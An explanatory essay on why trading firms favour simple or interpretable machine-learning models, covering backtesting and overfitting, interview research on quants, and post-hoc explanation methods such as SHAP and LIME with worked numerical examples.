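# Why traders ask for simple or explainable machine-learning models

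## Trading models, and why some cannot be explained

Many trading firms use machine learning, in which a computer fits a statistical model to data, to forecast prices and decide what to buy and sell. A firm often has two models to choose from for the same job. One is opaque, meaning that even its builders cannot describe how it gets from its inputs to its forecast, but it does better in tests on past data. The other tests somewhat worse but is simple, with few enough inputs and parameters that a person can trace each forecast by hand. Someone who built neither model, typically a senior manager, has to approve one before the firm uses it to trade real money.

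Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance*, quote a quant (a specialist who builds mathematical or statistical models for trading or investment) at a large UK hedge fund. The fund's quants had a model that had done well on ten years of past data and was the best they had ever produced. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from.

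### From data to order

A fund that trades shares once a day might start with data on prices, trading volumes, company accounts and perhaps news. A quant uses the data to compute signals, which are numbers that might bear on future prices, such as a share's return over the past month. A model combines the signals into a forecast, say a gain of 0.2 per cent over the next five days. A further calculation turns the forecast into a position, the amount of the share to hold, given how risky it is and what else the fund owns. Software then sends an exchange an order for the difference between that position and the fund's current holding.

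The dataset in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) is an example of what a model uses in the early steps. It has three signals, which are returns over non-overlapping past periods. Each row pairs one day's signals with the return over the following days. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that bring its forecasts closest to those later returns.

Quants look after the signals and the forecast. Portfolio managers decide how much of the firm's money each strategy gets, and traders run the strategies from day to day. Risk managers set limits on positions and losses. In larger firms, risk managers also take part in model risk management, which means checking, approving and monitoring the firm's models, partly through people who did not build them. In a small proprietary firm, which trades its own money, one person may do several of these jobs.

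In fast markets, none of these people can review individual trades before they happen. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe a basic strategy that uses the electronic order book, an exchange's record of all the orders to buy or sell. If buy orders pile up quickly, the price will probably rise, so the algorithm buys at once and sells after the rise. Min and Borch doubt that such a simple strategy is still widely profitable, but the fastest algorithms respond to the order book within millionths or billionths of a second. People therefore have to use their judgement when they approve the model and set its limits.

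### What the tests measure

The approver's main evidence is the backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past data. A quant might take the rule "buy after three days of falling prices", apply it to prices from 2010 to 2020 and add up the profit. Min and Borch found that the firms they interviewed routinely did comprehensive backtesting, then put money into a new strategy only gradually.

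Traders usually sum up a backtest in a Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

Volatility here is the standard deviation of returns, and all figures are normally annual. If a strategy returns 8 per cent a year with a volatility of 10 per cent, and safe government debt pays 3 per cent, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

A good Sharpe ratio can come from overfitting, which means fitting the noise in past data, so that a model does well on that data and fails on new data. For example, a rule to buy on the second Tuesday in March every year, because prices happened to rise on that day in nine years out of ten, is overfitted. The risk grows with the number of strategies a team tries. Suppose it backtests 1,000 unrelated and worthless strategies on ten years of data each. If returns are independent from one period to the next, the measured Sharpe ratios will scatter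 around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.32 (one divided by the square root of ten). The best of the thousand will have a ratio of about 1 by luck alone, so it will look better than a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5.

The usual check for overfitting is an out-of-sample test, which runs the model on data that its builders did not use. For example, they fit the model to 2010–2017 and then run it on 2018–2020. A model that does well on the earlier years and badly on the later ones is probably overfitted. The test becomes less reliable with reuse, because a team that repeatedly tests on the same later years and keeps whatever passes ends up fitting those years too. *Machine Learning* (2022) also warns that k-fold cross-validation does not work well for backtests. This standard method splits the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. One reason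 it works poorly is that it lets a model train on 2019 and then "forecast" 2015.

Neither test protects against regime change, a shift in market conditions that makes past patterns unreliable. A bond strategy fitted to a decade of falling interest rates may pass every out-of-sample test within that decade and then lose money when rates rise.

Firms also test less than they could. *The virtue of simplicity* (Hansen, 2020) describes a 2018 London conference at which a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank (a bank that settles other firms' trades) presented a machine-learning model that was nearly ready for use. When someone in the audience asked why the team had run so few tests, the presenter replied, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

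### Why financial data are hard to learn from

Machine learning does well at recognising faces partly because the basic features of a face don't change. A senior director at one of the UK's largest quantitative hedge funds told Hansen and Borch that with facial recognition or self-driving cars "there is something behind the data", while much of what lies behind market data is spurious and changes quickly.

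If a pattern reliably predicts a rise, traders buy ahead of it and the pattern fades. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) therefore treats the weak signal as a product of the market mechanism, not necessarily a basic feature of the data. The remaining signal is small. In IBTimes UK's *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning*, a speaker for Man AHL puts the odds at "slightly more than a coin flip" and says the firm spreads its tiny edge over hundreds of instruments.

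If a forecast of direction is right 51% of the time, and gains and losses are the same size, it takes about 10,000 independent trades for the record to be two standard deviations better than chance. At one trade per trading day, that is about forty years. Trading hundreds of shares at once helps less than it seems to, because shares tend to rise and fall together, so the results are not hundreds of independent observations.

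Candidate signals are plentiful. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) refers to the "factor zoo", researchers' name for the hundreds of published predictors, and notes that the number of possible predictors grows rapidly relative to the effective sample. A researcher who tests 200 useless predictors at the usual 5 per cent level should expect ten to pass.

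The patterns in market data change over time. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) formalizes this by treating each past period as a batch of observations that may come from a different probability distribution. The model has to perform well on the current distribution, from which nobody has any observations yet. A builder who wants more data must use older periods, which may resemble the present less.

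A flexible model has more freedom to fit both real relationships and chance patterns. Where most of the variation is noise, as *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* points out, the second effect can quickly outweigh the first. Many quants therefore invoke Ockham's razor, the rule that one should not add things without need.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that financial data are often more predictable than they appear. With a finite sample, even a good method captures only part of a pattern, and the paper derives a lower bound on the shortfall. If that is right, a poor measured fit does not show that there is little to find, and market noise alone is not enough reason to reject complex models. The argument does not make any particular backtest more reliable, however, because a shortage of data also makes it easier to mistake false patterns for real ones.

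### A regression and a neural network

A linear regression on three signals is about the simplest forecasting model in use:

forecast = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The x's are the signals, and the other four numbers are estimated by fitting the model. Suppose x₁ is last month's return and b₁ is 0.02. If the share rose by 5 per cent last month, that term adds 0.1 percentage points to the forecast. If the forecast looks odd, a portfolio manager can find the term responsible, ask whether there is still reason to believe in it, and remove it if there isn't.

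A deep neural network also turns inputs into a forecast by arithmetic, but in many layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it. A modest network with 100 inputs, three layers of 256 units and one output has 157,697 parameters. Training starts with random values for these parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on past data.

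The builders of such a network wrote the code, chose and cleaned the training data, and can print out every weight. They can also recompute any forecast and get the same number. But they cannot explain, briefly enough for a person to follow, why particular inputs gave a particular forecast. No single weight means anything in market terms, because its effect depends on thousands of others. A quant at a US hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that with ten or more layers "you cannot keep track". Without such an explanation, the builders also have trouble predicting what the network will do in conditions unlike those of the training data, or telling whether it has fitted noise. A firm that adopts the model to reduce its uncertainty about the market therefore becomes uncertain about the model itself, a problem Hansen and Borch call "critical model uncertainty".

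"Simple" and "interpretable" don't mean quite the same thing, though people in the industry often use them interchangeably. An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly, without a second tool to explain it, and it need not be small. A model that adds up 200 curves, one for each signal, is interpretable because anyone can look at any curve and see what it contributes, even though nobody could hold all 200 in mind. A model can also be small without being interpretable. For example, a person can't directly read a regression on three signals if one of them is the output of a neural network.

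A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Shapley values, for example, divide a forecast among its inputs, while a surrogate model is a readable model that imitates the opaque one. The network stays as opaque as before, and the explanation the approver receives may be wrong.

### Who writes the rules

*Machine learning and social action in markets* (Borch and Min, 2022) divides automated trading systems into two generations. In first-generation systems, people write the trading rules. According to ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, a trader usually studies the market and defines a strategy, which programmers turn into code of the form "if this happens, then do that". In second-generation systems, people choose the type of model and prepare the data, and training produces the trading rules. Tyler Capital,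 a London firm of about 50 people that Min and Borch studied closely, has used only second-generation systems since 2014.

Trading rules written by people can still behave in ways they don't expect. In August 2012, a piece of dormant code at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, unexpectedly became active and sent millions of erroneous orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. But somebody at Knight could in principle have read that code and seen what it would do. That may not be possible with second-generation systems, which produce their own rules. *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading* (Borch, 2022) finds that firms lack insight into how and why some of these systems produce their rules, and that firms also need different knowledge, particularly for times when markets shift dramatically.

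Second-generation models can still be readable. For example, anyone can read a short decision tree, even if a computer derived it from data. It is unclear how widely second-generation algorithms are used. Min and Borch wrote that most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still carried out human-defined instructions, whereas ScienceNordic reported that second-generation algorithms dominate the markets. Neither source gives a count.

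### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what researchers know about how trading firms choose between such models comes from a single project, AlgoFinance, which studied automated trading from 2017 onwards. Borch led it at Copenhagen Business School with a European Research Council grant. Its papers give different numbers of interviews, so readers could mistake them for separate studies.

Hansen and Borch count 182 interviews, conducted from late 2017 to late 2020. Min and Borch count 189, conducted at 141 institutions from September 2017 to December 2020, and name Hansen among the colleagues who helped conduct them. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists both papers as outputs of the same project. In the project's official report there, *Algorithmic Finance*, the team puts its total at "almost 200". Two separate samples would total 371 interviews, so if the project's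 total was below 200, the papers must share at least 172.

The figure of 213 interviews appears in two 2022 papers, Borch's own and the one he wrote with Min. Neither abstract shows how many of these interviews were used in earlier papers. Most likely, the 213 are the older interviews plus a couple of dozen more. If 213 was the project's full total, the samples of 182 and 189 have at least 158 interviews in common. *The Stack Inversion* (2024) again uses 182 interviews. Borch's book on the subject, announced in the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), draws on "more than 200". Nobody outside the team can check which interviews the samples share, because the researchers promised their informants anonymity and do not share the data.

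These papers therefore do not independently confirm one another. When three of them report that traders distrust opaque models, they draw on one body of testimony that the same few people collected and interpreted. The same case may also appear in more than one paper. Hansen and Borch describe a neural network that flags abnormal trading by the clients of a European clearing bank, which is very probably the model Hansen saw at the London conference.

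The number of interviews that bear on machine learning is also smaller than the totals suggest. Of Hansen and Borch's 182 interviews, 45 were with people who had applied machine learning themselves, some of them to risk management rather than trading. Twelve of the 45 discussed overfitting. Borch and Min's abstract gives a larger figure, 94 of 213, but it uses a looser criterion, counting interviews with people who worked at firms that used machine learning.

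The fieldwork is still reasonably strong. The team talked to people in Chicago, New York, London and Amsterdam, in an industry where firms guard their methods. At Tyler Capital, Min and Borch held 23 interviews with 18 people, made three visits and read 324 pages of internal documents. The project's report also describes a rift between traders who embraced opaque models and traders who distrusted them. But most of the interviews are now about six years old or older, and few outside studies can be used to check them. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) drew on a separate group of fourteen senior executives for the UK government, but it was published too early to tell us much about systems that firms began to adopt in the mid-2010s.

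## The case for models simple enough to understand

Many people who argue for simple trading models build machine-learning systems for a living. Hansen interviewed quants who apply machine learning to finance about how they control their models' complexity. He found that they use Ockham's razor as a rule of thumb when developing and deploying models.

### Ockham's razor as a working rule

Adding a fourth signal to a regression on three will almost always improve its fit to past data, even if the new signal is worthless, so a better fit is no reason to add it. Under Occam's razor, a quant should leave the signal out unless there is a good reason to include it. In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) apply a similar rule to replacing a linear regression with a more elaborate model. They would switch only if the new model performed better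 by an economically significant amount.

According to Hansen, quants follow Occam's razor because it keeps models comprehensible and makes the modelling process easier to predict and control, which also makes it easier to hold someone accountable for the result. When quants talk about having a "feel" for a model, they mean that they grasp its basic logic and can interpret its output, though they don't claim to follow every calculation. For example, a quant might know that a model buys shares that have risen steadily and sells them when markets become volatile. The quant could then notice a forecast that doesn't fit this pattern, even without being able to reproduce it.

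Having a feel for a model is a lower standard than being able to trace each forecast by hand, and a fairly large model could meet it. But it is easier for traders to be wrong about whether they have that feel. They can check each step of a formula, while a feel for a model is partly a guess about what it will do next, based on what it has done so far. That guess may not be seriously tested until market conditions are unfamiliar.

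Ockham's razor is open to dispute. Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* covers a 2025 paper that questions how much scientists rely on it, and some finance researchers find that large models forecast returns better than small ones. Hansen's quants use the razor as a practical compromise in an impatient industry where, according to Hansen, what ultimately matters is whether an algorithm consistently makes money.

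### Uncertainty about the model itself

Hansen and Borch contrast critical model uncertainty with natural uncertainty, a fund's uncertainty about what other traders will do. A model that finds regularities in market data turns some natural uncertainty into risk, which the fund can measure and limit. If the model is opaque, the fund takes on critical model uncertainty in exchange.

Hansen and Borch adapted the term from the sociologist Thévenot, who wrote about situations in which people have no agreed way to interpret an action. One of his examples is a blood donor, whose decision doesn't follow market logic but isn't simply an act of sympathy either. People who disagree about the donor at least have interpretations to debate, but Hansen and Borch argue that a deep neural network may have no interpretation that a person can use.

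They also draw on March and Simon, two organisation theorists, who noticed that organisations tend to pass on conclusions without the evidence. If someone summarises questionnaires in a table, for example, a manager who receives only the table can't check it against the questionnaires. The manager has to judge it by how much they trust the person who made it and what they know of that person's biases. A portfolio manager can judge a human analyst's forecast the same way. If the forecast comes from an opaque network, the manager can still trust the people who trained it, but those people don't know what biases it has.

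Understanding a model matters less when someone can check its output by other means. At the clearing bank whose network flags abnormal trading, if a client that normally trades once every fifteen minutes suddenly sends ten thousand transactions in a second, a risk manager can call and ask whether something is wrong. The call is a good check on the alarm even if nobody knows why the network raised it, but it won't reveal abnormal trading that the network missed.

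A fund cannot ask anyone whether its forecast of next week's share price is right. It finds out by making or losing money, and because the signal in prices is so weak, it may need thousands of trades to tell a bad model from bad luck. Critical model uncertainty is therefore a bigger problem for trading than for this kind of monitoring.

### What traders will put money on

The quant at a US hedge fund who complained of losing track of deep networks also told Hansen and Borch that a trader or portfolio manager who doesn't understand a model "would never put money on it". The quant said many traders have a background in maths or physics but forget it after a couple of years without practice.

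The quant thought the traders had a point. The quant had priced exotic products, which are complicated, often custom-made financial contracts. Some were so complicated that their risks in a given market environment were very difficult to understand. The quant considered it very risky to use a model without being comfortable with how it behaves under stress. Linear regressions, on the other hand, "are always going to be around, because they are intuitive".

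This is one person's account of other people's behaviour, but Hansen and Borch heard similar things elsewhere. Except at a few firms entirely committed to complex machine learning, traders and portfolio managers tended to be uncomfortable with models they struggled to understand. A software developer who had worked at a high-frequency trading firm in Chicago became sceptical of anyone who claimed to trade with machine learning. The firm had hired people to recreate machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere, but the copies seldom worked, and the developer compared the results to a coin toss.

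Traders who say in interviews that they dislike opaque models might still fund one that made enough money. But the managers of at least one firm, the UK hedge fund, acted on their unease and refused to trade on its best model.

Investment managers with an interest in machine learning also accept that small models have advantages. Acadian's *Machine Learning in Quant Investing* explains the appeal of more flexible methods, but says that linear models have lasted for good reasons, including that they are transparent and don't need much data. *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?* (2020), a paper from the investment firm AQR, calls small models rigid and oversimplified but notes that they work with small datasets.

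Another of Hansen and Borch's interviewees, a former portfolio manager who now provides analytics, also wanted a limit on simplicity. Asset managers "will need to understand how you got to that answer", they said, so a model should be transparent enough for its basic logic to be clear. But it should also be complex enough to do its job and to be hard for others to copy.

Copying is a real concern because a pattern fades when too many people trade on it. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) found that the Sharpe ratios of 72 published strategies for picking shares fell by about half after publication, though some of that fall is probably due to overfitting rather than copying. Complexity is also only one way to protect a model, since a firm that trades its own money can keep even a two-line formula secret. This interviewee's advice makes most sense for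 a firm that has to show clients how its model works.

### A model with two inputs

The following model is simple enough for anyone to work out by hand:

position = 100 × (0.6M − 0.4V)

M is momentum, a measure of how much a share has risen recently, and V is the share's volatility. Both are in standard deviations from their averages, so 0 means average and 1 means fairly high. The position is in thousands of shares. A positive, or long, position means the fund owns the shares and gains when the price rises, while a negative, or short, position means it has sold borrowed shares and gains when the price falls.

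When M is 1 and V is 0.5, the position is 100 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 40 long. If the market then becomes turbulent and V rises to 3, the position becomes 100 × (0.6 − 1.2), or 60 short. The fund has gone from owning 40,000 shares to being short 60,000, although the share's momentum, M, hasn't changed.

A trader can foresee this reversal from the formula. With M at 1, the position falls to zero when V reaches 1.5 and turns short beyond that. The trader can also judge whether the reversal makes sense, since high volatility is a good reason to hold less of a share but less obviously a reason to bet against one that is rising. A trader who decides that the reversal is a mistake can cap V at 1.5, so that the position at M = 1 never goes below zero, or drop the volatility term, which leaves the position at 60 long.

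If the two weights came from a regression, the 0.6 on momentum estimates what momentum adds once the model has allowed for volatility. Refitting the model without volatility can change that weight. Suppose M and V have a correlation of −0.5, because shares that have risen tend to be calmer. A regression on momentum alone would then give it a weight of 0.8, and the position would be 80 long. A trader who just deletes the volatility term therefore gets a different position from a quant who refits the model, and they should know which they want.

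A trader can see from the formula which combinations of inputs to worry about. With an opaque model, the trader would have to find them by typing in values, such as M = 1 and V = 3, and seeing what comes out. That would work with two inputs, but with 100 inputs, each of which can be high or low, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Four reasons, and what each requires

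People who prefer simple models usually want one or more of four benefits. The model may overfit less, and people can foresee what it will do under stress, adjust one part of it, and explain it to others. Some of these benefits require a simple model, while others require only an interpretable one.

Computer scientists similarly distinguish between understanding a model as a whole and understanding its individual components. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls the first simulatability and the second decomposability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives a practical test: a model has simulatability if a person could look over all of it in one go and work out what it would produce in a particular case. Size matters even if every part is easy to understand, because nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head, as *Principles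 and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

A generalized additive model adds up curves, one per signal. With 200 curves, it fails the test for simulatability but is still decomposable. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that such models keep much of the readability of a linear regression because they leave out interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one input depends on another. Leaving out interactions also limits what the models can learn. If momentum predicts returns only in calm markets, a purely additive model will miss that dependence.

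A readable model can still be flexible enough to overfit. Those 200 curves could follow every bump in the past data and still be easy to look at. To reduce overfitting, a builder has to use a simple model, or at least restrict the model's flexibility in another way, such as by penalising large weights during training.

Overfitting is a large worry. Of the 45 people Hansen and Borch spoke to who worked with machine learning, 12 raised it, and they saw it as an imminent problem. The conversations were loosely structured, so the other 33 may well have worried about it too. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) covers 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live performance than in the backtest.

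Falck and colleagues provide some evidence that simpler strategies keep more of their performance after publication. They counted the operations each published signal required, such as dividing one accounting figure by another. Among the 60 strategies they could replicate reasonably well, those with one or two operations kept about 92% of their Sharpe ratio after publication, while those with more kept about 43%. The evidence is weaker than this gap suggests, because only about 15 strategies were in the simpler group and the complex ones tended to be published later, when strategies of all kinds were decaying faster. Publication date explained 31% of the variation in decay, compared with 11% for the number of operations.

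Simplicity also offers little protection against a chance result if someone found the formula by trying thousands of others. Arnott and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple but worthless strategy, which buys shares whose ticker symbol (the short code an exchange uses for a company) has S as its third letter and shorts those whose third letter is U. They found it by testing combinations of letters on New York Stock Exchange data from 1963 to 1988. It then did even better from 1989 to 2015. Over the whole period it earned nearly 6 per cent a year beyond what its market risk would explain, and it gained almost 50 per cent during the financial crisis.

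Simplicity helps prevent overfitting, and being able to read the rule makes any overfitting easier to notice. Anyone who sees that this rule depends on the letters S and U will reject it. If a neural network had picked up the same pattern from ticker symbols among its inputs, the people running it might never have known.

To predict how a model will behave under stress, a trader usually needs the model to be simple. In an additive model, a trader can look at the curve for volatility and see the most that volatility could ever take off the forecast. That is enough if only volatility changes, but in a crisis dozens of inputs may move at once, and the trader needs to know their combined effect. This is obvious with two inputs, but with 200 curves the trader has to choose scenarios to run through a computer. Even so, this is easier than with a deep network because the effects simply add up.

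People can adjust one part of a model as long as the model is interpretable. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model by hand. In one demonstration, the model predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians know that this risk rises gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, and they can use the tool to redraw that stretch of the age curve to match without changing the rest of the model. A portfolio manager could flatten the far end of a volatility curve in the same way, even if the model had 199 other curves.

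Being able to adjust a model is not always a benefit. Arnott and colleagues warn against tweaking a live model when it does worse than expected. Each tweak overfits the model further to its recent failures and may make live results even worse. The warning applies less to a cap on volatility that a trader sets in advance to rule out an extreme position.

An interpretable model can also be enough for explaining the model to other people, if they are willing to look at it in parts. An additive model's forecast is exactly the sum of its signals' contributions. If five signals account for most of today's forecast, the quant can show those five to a portfolio manager, and the explanation will be accurate but incomplete. Someone who wants to understand the whole model at once before committing money, as the US quant's traders seem to, will still ask for a small one.

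### When a good story fits a bad pattern

One objection to simple models is that a trader who can read a model will find a reason why it works, whether or not it does. A spurious pattern with a plausible explanation may be more dangerous than one inside an opaque network, because the explanation makes people confident.

Few people would trust a pattern based on ticker letters, but stranger patterns can sound respectable when they are described in accounting terms. Arnott and colleagues describe a study in which three other researchers tested 2.1 million share-picking strategies built from accounting data and found 17 that passed strict statistical and economic hurdles. One took a company's long-term debt issuance, subtracted its redeemable preferred stock, and divided the result by its minimum rental commitments four years in the future. Arnott and colleagues see little or no economic foundation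 for it, but a determined analyst could still explain either result, by saying that companies with a high ratio had borrowed too much if they did badly, or were investing with confidence if they did well.

Arnott and colleagues reply that a researcher should start with an economic reason to expect a pattern and then design tests that could prove it wrong. An explanation that comes after the data is worth very little, since the opposite result would have led to the opposite explanation. On this view, intuition is useful for choosing what to test, but it shouldn't be used to confirm the results afterwards.

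This advice is hard to follow completely because, as Arnott and colleagues themselves point out, researchers have lived through the periods they test on. Someone who remembers which shares collapsed in 2008 can't form a hypothesis about that year without being influenced by what happened. An approver also can't tell from a presentation whether the explanation came before or after the results.

Some evidence also suggests that stories protect investors less than the reply implies. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared about 200 published predictors of share returns with predictors mined from data. They generated some 29,000 accounting ratios without using any theory and, for each published predictor, selected the ratios that had done well over the same original sample period. After that period, the published predictors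 kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ones kept 51%.

Predictors backed by a risk-based explanation or a formal mathematical model did somewhat worse after the sample ended than the others. The search also found many of the themes in the published research, such as corporate investment and share issuance, sometimes decades before anyone published them.

The result counts against trusting a model because it makes economic sense, but it has limits. The predictors date from 1973 to 2016, and nobody knows how many of the researchers thought of the theory before they saw the data. If most of them added it afterwards, the study confirms the warning about theories added after the fact but provides little evidence about theories that came first. The mined ratios weren't meaningless either, since they all came from company accounts, which have more to do with a share's value than the letters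 in its ticker do. The study also compares single signals that are all easy to calculate, so it doesn't test simple models against opaque ones.

Traders tend to mean one of two things by understanding a model, either knowing what it will do or knowing why it should make money. The objection damages the second kind of understanding, because a person can be quite wrong about why momentum predicts returns, but it does much less harm to the first. A trader who reads the two-input formula can see that the position will turn short when volatility rises, and can limit the size of that short position, even if the momentum pattern is a fluke. In that case, the limit will prevent the sudden 60,000-share bet against the company, but the fund will still lose money on momentum, more slowly.

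## The case for explaining complex models after they are built

The managers of the UK hedge fund turned down its best model because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Other people in the industry would have kept the model and used a separate method to explain it. Daniele Bianchi, an associate professor of finance at Queen Mary University of London, defended this approach at a conference for quants. He called the usual choice between a simple model that people can explain and a complex one that works better "a false dilemma", Risk.net reports in *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*.

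Part of Bianchi's case is that explaining a model has become easier. It used to take a dedicated developer, but quants can now do it with open-source code, in minutes for most models and hours for very complex ones. Models that are hard to understand take longer to approve, so a firm that can explain its models may start trading on them sooner. Bianchi accepts that each explanation method is imperfect, but he thinks firms can shorten the wait for approval by using several together.

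A better reason to want explanations is that they can reveal faults that tests miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on posts it hadn't trained on. Explanations of individual predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts came from the same collection and shared this pattern, so the test couldn't expose the fault.

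The same kind of check would probably expose a neural network that had learned to trade on ticker letters, even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a trading model, the inputs are the players and the forecast is the payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the idea into a widely used method called SHAP.

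A quant gives the software the trained model, the inputs behind one forecast and a sample of past data. The software returns one number per input, in the same units as the forecast. Each number shows how much that input moved the forecast above or below its average.

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, and forecasts returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast is 0 with neither input, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. The software adds the inputs in every possible order, notes how much the forecast changes each time, and takes the average:

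| Order | Change when A is added | Change when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The method attributes 6 of the forecast's 10 basis points to input A and 4 to input B. Separately, the two inputs account for only 6 basis points in total. The other 4 appear only when both inputs are present, and the method splits them equally between A and B.

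With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests a sample. Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that give each input a share and add the shares up, only this one has three properties they wanted. The shares add up to the forecast, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls if the model changes to rely on it more.

For a linear regression with independent inputs, SHAP just returns the model's terms. In the earlier formula, position = 100 × (0.6M − 0.4V), suppose momentum M is 1 and volatility V is 3. Momentum contributes +60 and volatility −120, for a total of −60, which is the 60,000-share short position. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and they designed SHAP for models that nobody can read this way.

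### When inputs overlap

A trained network needs a value for every input, so to get a forecast "with A alone", the software fills in B with values from past data and averages the resulting forecasts. There are two common ways to choose those values. The interventional version takes B from any past day, while the conditional version takes it only from days when A was about the same as it is now.

The choice can change the explanation substantially. Suppose the model uses only A, and B is an exact copy of A. The average forecast is 0 and today's forecast is 10. Under the interventional version, B makes no difference to the forecast, so A gets 10 and B gets 0. Under the conditional version, knowing B's value also means knowing A's, so either input alone is enough to produce the forecast of 10. Whichever input comes first in the order gets all the credit, so each gets 5 when averaged over both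 orders.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example like this to argue against the conditional version, because it gives credit to an input that the model ignores. They see the inputs as causes of the model's output, so they think an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes an input. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but often calculated it interventionally because that was easier, and Janzing and colleagues think the interventional calculation is better than the conditional definition.

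The problem also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a regression that predicts how diabetes progresses. It used only three of its ten inputs, yet the conditional version gave credit to the other seven. When they added a little noise to the data, all ten inputs got equal credit, because the noise had made every value unique and any single input was enough to identify the patient. Share returns rarely repeat to the last decimal place either, so a quant who uses this version has to group similar days, and the answer depends on how broad the groups are.

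The interventional version has a different weakness, which is that it mixes values that never occur together. If the inputs include a share's highest and lowest prices from the previous day, the software may pair one day's high with another day's low that is above it. The network never trained on inputs like these, so its forecast for them means little, but the software still includes that forecast in the average.

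Someone could exploit this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by other researchers who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic rows that the explanation software created. The explanations made the models look fair. Trading firms should take this risk seriously if the people who want a model approved also produce its explanation.

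Specialists still disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost everything, while other researchers prefer the conditional one for risk management because it avoids impossible combinations. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

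They tested this in two settings. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, because its top inputs were ones the model used. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 genes out of 1,000, trained a model on the results and tried to identify the 40. The conditional ranking did better here, because it also gave credit to relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of similar ones.

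Traders could make the same distinction. A trader who wants to know which input to cap should use the interventional version, while a researcher who wants to know which signals carry information about returns may learn more from the conditional one. A chart for a risk manager should be labeled with the version that produced it.

Copies can also change the credit that other inputs get. If the earlier model with forecasts of 0, 4, 2 and 10 gains an input C that is an exact copy of B, A's credit under the conditional version rises from 6 to about 6.7. B and C together get about 3.3, down from B's original 4, while the forecast is still 10. Trading data are full of near-copies, such as eleven-month and twelve-month momentum, so an input's importance can depend on what else a quant chose to include.

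It isn't obvious how the software should treat copies. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the example of two identical videos on an online platform, one of which is an unauthorised copy. The original should get all the credit, but nobody can tell which one it is from the data alone. A quant has the same problem when two data vendors sell the fund nearly identical signals.

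### A simple model around one forecast

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains a forecast by fitting a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour nearby. It works on any model, because it only needs to run the model and look at the output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the inputs as features that are either present or absent, such as "momentum is high".
2. Remove random sets of these features to make many altered versions of the input, and run the opaque model on each.
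3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the original.
4. Pick a handful of features and fit a weighted linear regression to the opaque model's outputs.

The user gets a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight. The model with inputs A and B forecasts 0 with neither input, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. If all four versions count equally, the regression gives A a weight of 6 and B a weight of 4, with a constant of −1. These add up to 9, although the forecast with both inputs is 10. If a version instead counts half as much for each feature removed, the weights become about 6.7 and 4.7. The weights differ only because the user has defined "close" differently, since the model and its forecast are the same.

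Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting these weights by rule of thumb, because the resulting parts may not add up to the forecast. One version of SHAP runs the same kind of regression, but with weights that produce the Shapley values.

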